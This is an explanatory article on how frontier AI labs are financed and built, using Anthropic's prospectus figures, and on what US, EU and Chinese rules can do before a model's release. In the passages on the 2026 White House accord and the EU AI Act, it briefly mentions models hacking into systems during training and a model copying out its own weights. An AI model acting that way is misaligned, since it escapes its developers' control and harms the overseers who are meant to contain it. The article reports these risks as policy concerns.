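# Public control over the financing and early design of frontier AI

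## How a frontier model is financed, built and released

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A company or division that develops such models is a lab; OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. A lab's founders set up a company, raise money and sign contracts for chips and data centres. Its researchers then design a model, gather data, train the model in two broad stages and use it inside the company. The lab then releases the model, which means making it available to anyone outside the lab. Most of the rules that governments have written for AI take effect at release. How much governments, regulators and courts can do in the earlier stages, from founding up to the first internal use of the trained model, is less settled.

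There were few detailed accounts of what the steps cost until October 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a prospectus. A company must file this document (form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic was the first stand-alone lab to file one. Its finances may not be typical, since a lab inside a company like Google can draw on the profits of other businesses.

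### Founding and raising money

A few people can found an AI company quickly and cheaply by registering it, writing its charter and dividing the votes. The main cost is legal fees. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), the seven founders still control most shareholder votes through a single share they own together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four founders can settle an ordinary question.

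Capital formation, which means raising equity and debt and signing long-term compute contracts, starts early and is almost continuous. The research firm S&P Global counted 15 Anthropic funding rounds in four years, or about one a quarter (*Generative AI funding*, 2026). The lab's managers propose terms, and investors accept or reject them. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. S&P Global estimated that AI companies raised more than $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding.

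Venture and growth funds, which buy shares in private companies, supply much of the equity. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion round led by the investment firm ICONIQ at a valuation of $183 billion. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that by May 2026 a $65 billion round had valued the company at around $965 billion. Few venture funds can invest on that scale.

Cloud and chip companies help finance frontier AI developers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and the two have promised up to $35 billion more if certain conditions are met, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Both companies also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, so some of the money returns to them as rent. Critics call these deals circular. S&P Global's analysts object that the deals inflate the earnings of large technology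 companies and concentrate risk in a small network of firms. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic stock in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of a state, also take part in this financing. Singapore's GIC posted the announcement of Anthropic's 2025 funding round on its website. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, is expected to share the cost of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate building plan with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

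Lenders have become important because new shares dilute the existing owners. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line from banks, but the larger loans go to other companies. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone lend to a newly created company. That company buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, which never owns the chips. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion and the lenders could lose $11 billion. The deal therefore gives Broadcom and the lenders a strong interest in Anthropic's continued growth.

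Public markets were the last source of financing. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November 2026 share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Contracting for chips and data centres

Most of this money pays for compute, the computing work that trains or runs a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Executives negotiate the contracts with suppliers, and the sums exceed anything the lab has raised. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations stood at $900.9 billion in its amended filing of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, roughly what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. About $380.9 billion more is due before the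 end of 2030, and the rest is due over the years to 2045.

A lab signs for computing capacity so far ahead because someone still has to build the data center, connect it to the grid and order the chips. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026); when demand exceeded its bookings in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price.

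The suppliers need the commitment as much as the lab does. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in half a year and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Other companies carry the data centres on their balance sheets and can finance them because the tenant has promised to pay. This may change somewhat, since Anthropic also plans data centres of its own (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

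Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the agreed minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach. Its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, can be ended by either side on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments, which then stood at $895.4 billion, was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, sites and regulatory approvals, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining commitments, about three quarters of the total, were firm.

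The conditions matter for public control because some of them make construction depend on a public body. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity in the United States, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

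The commitments are also a bet on demand. Amodei has said that if you misjudge the growth rate by a year, "then you go bankrupt", and that Anthropic therefore plans around a pessimistic scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. A lab in this position needs to keep producing better models to pay for capacity it ordered before designing them.

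### Designing, training and using the model

Research leads decide the model's architecture, size and mix of data. They first spend months testing their choices on small models, while other teams collect, license and clean text, code and images. Companies count the cost of this work as part of their general research spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It does not disclose how it divides capacity between uses, but Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use, compared with $2.38 billion on serving customers.

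Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, follows. The model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of data, in one training run, meaning one continuous computation that produces or improves a model. Senior managers approve the run because it occupies so many chips at once. Labs seldom publish the length or price of a run, but a standard approximation gives the order of magnitude:

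C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the parameters. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run lasts 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, it costs about $210 million. Real runs vary widely around these values, but a single run of this kind would account for less than 4% of Anthropic's half-yearly bill. Experiments, abandoned runs, later training and internal use can easily cost more than the run that produces the finished model.

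Post-training then shapes what the model does. Engineers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. This stage can make the model more capable as well as more restrained. It takes weeks or months, and a lab can repeat it many times on the same pre-trained model, so it has no natural end date. Research and safety teams run it and test the results.

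Labs often start using a model internally before they finish testing it. A lab's managers decide whether to do this and for how long, and they don't have to sell or announce the model first. Internal use is also substantial. According to Mint, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. A lab may therefore already be using an unreleased model to help build its successor.

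Executives also decide on release, under whatever oversight the board provides. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic itself will judge whether it has kept that promise. A lab can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but not one whose parameters it has published for anyone to download. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and restored them some weeks later with new safeguards and, by its own account, closer work with the US government on testing before release.

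### The four conditions of leverage

A lever is a specific legal or financial power that a public body can use on a lab or its backers. Many public bodies hold levers somewhere along this sequence. Leverage is the power to change a step in development, and it is harder to have because it requires four things together.

To control a step, a public body needs legal authority over it, notice of it while it can still be changed, and a party in its jurisdiction that can carry out the order. That party need not be the lab. In the Broadcom deal, the equipment belongs to a financing company and the money to banks, and either might be easier to reach than a lab that trains abroad.

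Finally, the body needs a sanction that costs a lab more than compliance. The likelihood of punishment matters as well as its size, and *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses enforcement in terms of certainty versus severity. If p is the probability that the sanction is imposed, S its cost to the lab and C the cost of complying, a lab that only counts money complies when p × S > C. A $1 billion fine with a one-in-five chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $200 million, which a lab might well accept to avoid a long delay.

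Compute contracts raise C because the lab still owes its suppliers during a delay. But the effect is smaller than the headline commitments suggest. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all purposes and reports more customer demand than it can serve, so it could use many of the chips from a halted training run to serve paying customers.

Suppose a regulator may halt or alter any training run above a certain amount of compute. The lab is in the same city, and the fine for disobeying would ruin it. The law requires labs to report each quarter's runs by the end of the following month. The lab starts the 35-day run described above on 4 January and finishes it on 8 February. When the report arrives on 30 April, the model has existed for eleven weeks, and the lab's engineers have been using it for most of that time. The regulator can still examine the model, and perhaps delay its release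 if another law permits, but it can no longer change the size of the run, the data or the decision to begin. It has authority, a lab within reach and a severe sanction, but no leverage over the training. Requiring labs to give notice 60 days before a run starts would give the regulator that leverage without any new power to punish.

### The Collingridge dilemma

With notice alone, that regulator would not have known what to ask for. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to control early in its life, when its effects are unknown. By the time they are known, control is expensive and slow because the technology is embedded in the economy. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, and advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct cheaply once they had learned more.

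In Collingridge's dilemma, a technology becomes harder to control as society learns more about its effects. Frontier AI fits this pattern, except that some aspects become harder to control before anyone has learned anything about the effects. A lab signs its compute contracts a year or more before the capacity arrives, and so before it can train or test the models that will run on it. The difficulty applies mainly to the scale of development. The choice of data, training method and safeguards remains open much longer, because the same chips can run a different design.

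The table lists each step with examples of public bodies that could act at it, whether their powers are strong or weak. Costs are Anthropic's unless marked otherwise.

| Step | Who decides | Time and cost | Public bodies that could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Founders | Weeks; mainly legal fees | Company registries, state attorneys general, courts |
| Raising money | Founders, board, investors | About one round a quarter; $141.1 billion by June 2026 | SEC, competition authorities, bank supervisors, foreign-investment screeners, sovereign funds as investors |
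| Contracting for compute | Executives, suppliers, lenders | 12 to 18 months ahead; $900.9 billion of obligations to 2045 | Energy regulators such as FERC, planning authorities, export-control agencies, competition authorities |
| Design and data collection | Research leads | Months; within the research bill | Data-protection authorities, courts in copyright cases |
| Pre-training | Senior managers, research leads | Weeks to months; about $210 million in the invented example | AI regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office |
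| Post-training | Research and safety teams | Weeks to months, often repeated; no separate figure | AI regulators, government testing institutes |
| Internal use | Executives | Open-ended; no separate figure | AI regulators, state agencies that receive risk reports |
| Release | Executives, board | Open-ended; $2.38 billion to serve customers in the first half of 2026 | AI regulators, consumer-protection agencies, testing institutes, courts |

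## Why AI rules have mostly applied at release

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. The laws they describe mostly concern how people use finished systems, such as spreading a deepfake in an election or screening job applicants with a biased tool. Far fewer rules target frontier labs, and most of those apply at release.

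Lawyers and policymakers commonly give five explanations for why AI rules have mostly applied at release. Drafters borrowed from product-safety law, which applies to goods once someone puts them on the market. Harm becomes visible only when people use a system. A general-purpose model has no defined use while a lab is building it, so nobody can say what it has to be safe for. Most states have no frontier lab, so they control only access to their own markets. Governments also want investment in AI.

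All five explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If governments waited because they lacked power over the labs, those with labs on their territory should have acted earliest. If they waited because they wanted the investment, those same governments had the most to lose by acting. The United States is the most useful test because it hosts most of the leading labs and its politicians have twice tried to impose duties that apply before release.

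### The research exemptions in Europe and China

Under European product-safety law, a manufacturer must meet most of its duties by the time it places a product on the market, meaning when it first supplies it in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same term for AI systems and general-purpose models. Article 2(8) accordingly exempts research, testing and development of a system or model from the Act before it is placed on the market or put into service. Other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

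Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university group can rely on this exemption indefinitely, but a lab that intends to sell its model has to rely on Article 2(8), whose exemption ends at release.

Rules that apply at release can still affect earlier steps. A manufacturer that sells a machine in the EU must be able to show that it designed the machine safely, so it has to consider the law during design. Release rules can influence a lab in the same way if it expects to release its model in Europe. They have less influence when a lab keeps a model for its own use for a year or never releases it. The Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models are a partial exception, because some of them begin before release.

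China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses the technology to provide services to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use it without offering such services are exempt. A Chinese lab can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without coming under the measures.

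The Chinese exemption was a late addition. The draft published in April 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, explicitly covered research and development. The regulator had power over Chinese labs and gave some of it up while they were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, most likely to help the industry. But the measures are largely about what the public reads and sees, and that concern begins at release.

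### Executive Order 14110

The first American attempt to reach the training stage came on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose a reporting duty on companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or that showed an intent to do so. These are powerful general models that could also serve military or criminal ends. The companies had to report:

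- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The hypothetical 35-day run in the previous section, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would have slightly exceeded the general threshold. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and capacity. At full speed, such a cluster would take 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

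Biden's order gave the government notice of training but no power to stop or change it. A president cannot create a reporting duty without a legal basis, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense. Using an existing law avoided a vote in Congress, but it left the duty without a statute of its own, so the next president could end it by signing an order.

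The duty had begun to take effect before that happened. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department was using the Act to compel reports. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on training under way or planned for the next six months, which would give enough warning to discuss a 35-day run before it started. The department had not adopted the rule when Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

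Trump revoked the reporting requirement because he objected to this kind of federal oversight, not because of any finding that labs were unable to report their plans. His order was titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. A lab knows what it intends to train, and telling the government costs little compared with the training run itself.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislators went further than Biden in August 2024, when they passed a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to impose safety duties on labs before they began training a model. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The hypothetical run, at about $210 million, would again have been covered.

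The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set requirements that a developer had to meet before training a model, but did not make the developer get anyone's permission to begin. The developer had to protect the future model against theft and misuse, and be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, put senior staff in charge of the protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's Attorney General.

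The bill would also have restricted internal use. A developer could not have used a covered model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. A lab would have had to consider this rule before using an unreleased model to work on the lab's own code.

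Earlier versions of the bill had set a much harder requirement. One, preserved by the bill tracker LegiPlex, provided for a "positive safety determination" before training, which a developer could make only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. A later draft called the result a "limited duty exemption" and freed qualifying models from most of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but could only find out by training it. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent labs from training frontier models at all.

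The Chamber was right about the difficulty of predicting a model's capabilities before training, but wrong about the consequence, because a developer who could not claim the exemption could still train the model, subject to the ordinary duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless agreed in *SB 1047* (2024) that it was confusing to ask for a judgement on a model "before it exists", and its amendments removed the exemption in June. Developers could carry out the remaining pre-training duties without knowing what the model would be able to do.

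The final text only partly resolved a second difficulty. The original developer stayed responsible for copies that other people had fine-tuned (trained further on new data) until the fine-tuning had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the compute that brought a model under the bill. The committee's analysts doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety across that much fine-tuning. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. Legislators responded by letting a state agency revise the threshold from 2027. They also softened the standard from "reasonable assurance" in the June text to "reasonable care" in the final one.

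The sanctions were weaker than the duties. Under the June text, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If only the computing for the hypothetical run counted, the maximum penalties would be $21 million and then $63 million. A court could also order the developer to delete the model. But these remedies were available only after harm, or where there was an imminent threat to public safety. California would have had authority over the training and a lab within reach, but if the lab had started training without any protocol, it might have faced no penalty for months or years.

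Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using a model's size and cost to decide whether the law applied. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, so such a law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted a framework based on empirical analysis of how capabilities were developing.

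These objections imply different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, the remedy is a better trigger or additional rules for small models, and the state could adopt either without dropping its rules for large ones. Only Newsom's complaint about deployment would move regulation back to release. According to Fortune (2024), he asked for a future bill that covered only AI deployed in high-risk environments. He did not claim in the message that labs would be unable to secure a model, prepare a shutdown or write a protocol before training, and he even wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted".

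Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill out of concern for innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owned the lab xAI, gave it cautious support. Trade associations campaigned against it. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public. Industry pressure does not fully explain the veto, because he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the preceding month, though by his own description those dealt with "specific, known risks". A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier developers.

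### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

With Executive Order 14110 gone, the states were the main source of new AI law, and the Trump administration targeted their laws next. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened states with burdensome AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed either the courts or Congress. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and Congress had a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

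The Colorado case helps in judging the administration's motives because that law addresses bias in systems that make important decisions about people and does not cover how labs train frontier models. The administration was therefore opposing AI rules in general, including those that apply at release or later.

In spring 2026 the federal government nevertheless began to want early access to the most capable models because of what they could do in cyberattacks. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Concerns about American competitiveness led the White House to call off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May, according to the law firm Taft's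 *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Defense One (2026) attributed the draft's withdrawal to industry complaints of overregulation.

On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The maximum fell to 30 days, and participation was voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. Because the definition does not depend on compute, the order avoids Newsom's objection to triggers based on size, but the test requires a working model.

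Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing new models. Agencies therefore gain no such power from this part of the order, but they keep any that they hold under other laws. Defense One read the clause more broadly, as forbidding agencies from imposing such requirements.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers could decline to take part in the review, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Developers that do take part may face probing questions about architecture and training data, so the review could affect the design of later models. Lawyers writing on the legal site Mondaq expected participation to be close to mandatory in practice, since a lab that refused would risk damage to its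 reputation and national-security scrutiny. They had some reason to expect this, because the Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So an administration opposed to licensing was willing to use compulsion, but only on a model that already existed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, signed by Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive their reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the main passages. The monitoring is to cover capabilities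 and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) "during training and deployment", and to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

The accord covers training, which the June order barely does, but it gives public bodies no new power over it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and it creates no legal duties. The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text prescribes no common testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The signatories did accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

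### Which explanations fit the record

Product-safety law explains the form of the European rules well, but it explains almost nothing about the rules in the United States, where Biden relied on a defense statute and California's legislators wrote new duties from scratch. Even in Europe, following product-safety law was a drafting choice, since the same legislators wrote separate duties that apply to general-purpose models regardless of their use.

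The argument that harm appears only in use fits most of the state laws that Curl and Rozenshtein describe, because a deepfake harms nobody until someone circulates it. It fits frontier models less well. Thieves can steal a model's weights before release, and a model can break into other systems during training, which is why the accord's signatories promised to watch for such break-ins. Courts can also deal with harm caused by building a system. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, scraped billions of photographs to build its database and agreed to a $50 million settlement in a privacy lawsuit. In that case the people harmed were identifiable and a privacy law already existed, but neither is usually true of the catastrophic risks that SB 1047 addressed.

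The argument that a general-purpose model has no defined use is stronger. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, show how much a model can change after its original developer has finished. Other people can cheaply undo its safety training, and most of the later enhancements they review improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The original developer cannot foresee all of these changes, but Williams and colleagues still conclude that rules on that developer will be necessary, because those who modify models are so numerous and varied. The lack of a defined use makes it unworkable to require a lab to certify in advance that a model will be harmless, but the lab can still be required to guard the weights.

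Limited jurisdiction explains why most countries have not regulated AI before release. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, distinguish the few "developer states", chiefly the United States and China, from "deployer states", whose companies adapt and use models built elsewhere. Deployer states can enforce rules against local businesses, but very few can do so against a large foreign developer. Hacker and colleagues advise them to work together through international technical standards. Limited jurisdiction cannot explain why the developer states waited, because the US federal government, California and China all had jurisdiction over labs. Each either stopped short of imposing binding safety duties before training or withdrew the rules it had.

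The remaining explanation, the wish for investment and the related fear of losing a race, has the best support in the American record. Trump opens his June order by crediting investment in AI to his "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration, and concerns about competitiveness delayed the stronger draft. But this explanation accounts better for how few and how weak the rules are than for when they apply, as the attack on Colorado's law shows. The rules that remain apply at release partly because the other reasons made them easiest to defend at that stage. By then a regulator has a finished model to test, and the investors have already paid for it.

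### Unworkable or opposed

One early duty in California's bill was unworkable because nobody could reliably certify before training that a frontier model would lack hazardous capabilities. Legislators removed it three months before the veto. The responsibility for fine-tuned copies was also doubtful, although it concerned what happened after training.

The other duties failed because people with power opposed them. The Assembly committee observed that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow. Anthropic's cautious support also suggests that a lab could have complied. In 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all opposed SB 1047, promised under the accord to monitor their models during training and submit to outside audits. Their promise makes it hard to argue that safety controls during training are impossible. It does not prove that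 every provision of SB 1047 would have worked, because it carries no liability and lets the companies set the standards, which makes it easier to keep than the law would have been.

Opponents had a reasonable case against the compute trigger, and they may have been right that liability would deter some developers, especially those that publish their weights. Both arguments concern whether the duties were worth the burden. The experience needed to settle them is missing because the Commerce Department's reporting duty lasted only about a year and no lab ever had to write a protocol under SB 1047.

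## Laws that already apply before release

Labs now have some binding duties before release. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission, in principle before training starts. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require labs to assess risks, protect their models and report to public bodies, but none expressly allows an agency to halt a training run on safety grounds. Older laws on personal data and copyright can constrain a model's design more directly, although legislators did not write them to address AI safety.

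### The EU AI Act's duties on the largest models

Articles 51 to 55 of the Act create a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning dangers specific to the most advanced models, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The hypothetical 35-day run, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would pass that threshold on its third day. The European Commission can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, so it may change.

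A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The second condition makes the duty apply earlier, because a lab must reserve chips before a run and so knows roughly how much compute it will use. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins and notify within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold.

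The notice gives only the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. A provider has reason to add more only if it wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission strongly advises providers making that argument to describe the model's architecture, data and training techniques. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and the provider cannot use its safeguards to support it. The Commission therefore learns that a large training run is coming, but has to ask the lab for details of the model's design.

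Article 55 contains the main safety duties. Providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, and expects providers to keep assessing risks from then on. It also treats the theft of a model's weights, including cases where a model copies out its own weights, as a reportable incident even if nobody has been hurt.

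Most providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes its requirements during development. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a high-level account of how it manages risk. It must also run lighter evaluations when training compute or the model's access to tools passes certain thresholds. But the signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it must submit the detailed report on the model's capabilities and test results only when it places the model on the market. Providers that don't sign must prove compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information.

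These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine providers, including those that fail to notify, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A demand to reduce risks might alter a training run in progress, but recall, the strongest measure available, is possible only after the provider has released the model.

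### Models that never reach the EU market

If a lab trains a model and never offers it in the EU, the Act probably does not apply to that model. To count as a provider, someone must place a model on the Union market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes the Act as regulating only models that reach that market. The Act's research exemption supports this reading. A lab can even sell a model elsewhere, as long as it excludes Europe "in a clear and unequivocal way". If a customer then builds the model into a product for Europeans, the customer becomes the provider.

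In the European Commission's view, a lab can place a model on the market just by using it internally. This happens if the lab could not supply a product or service to outsiders without that use, or if the use affects people's rights in the Union. A lab that uses an unreleased model to screen messages to a chatbot it sells in Europe would plausibly meet this test. It is less clear whether a lab meets it by having the model write code for its next model.

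The European Commission has also read the Act more broadly. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts models used for purely internal processes, but the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. On that reading, a lab could owe the full duties for a model that no outsider ever uses. But a recital cannot create a duty on its own, and the Act still defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers either, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. Until it does, a lab with no plans to sell in Europe has a good argument that it need not notify anyone. Most labs do want to sell there, and Europe largely depends on this for early notice of new models.

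### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws set a higher threshold and much smaller fines, but they explicitly address internal use. California's governor signed the first of them in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a general model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

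The revenue test leaves out some new labs, which could raise billions and train a model above the threshold before selling anything. Such a lab would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or report on internal use, and SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. Investors' revenue counts only if they control the lab, so a minority stake held by a technology company would not bring the lab under the rules for large developers.

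A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights and how it reviews risks when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must also publish a report on each new model, but the report isn't due until the developer makes the model available to a third party. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

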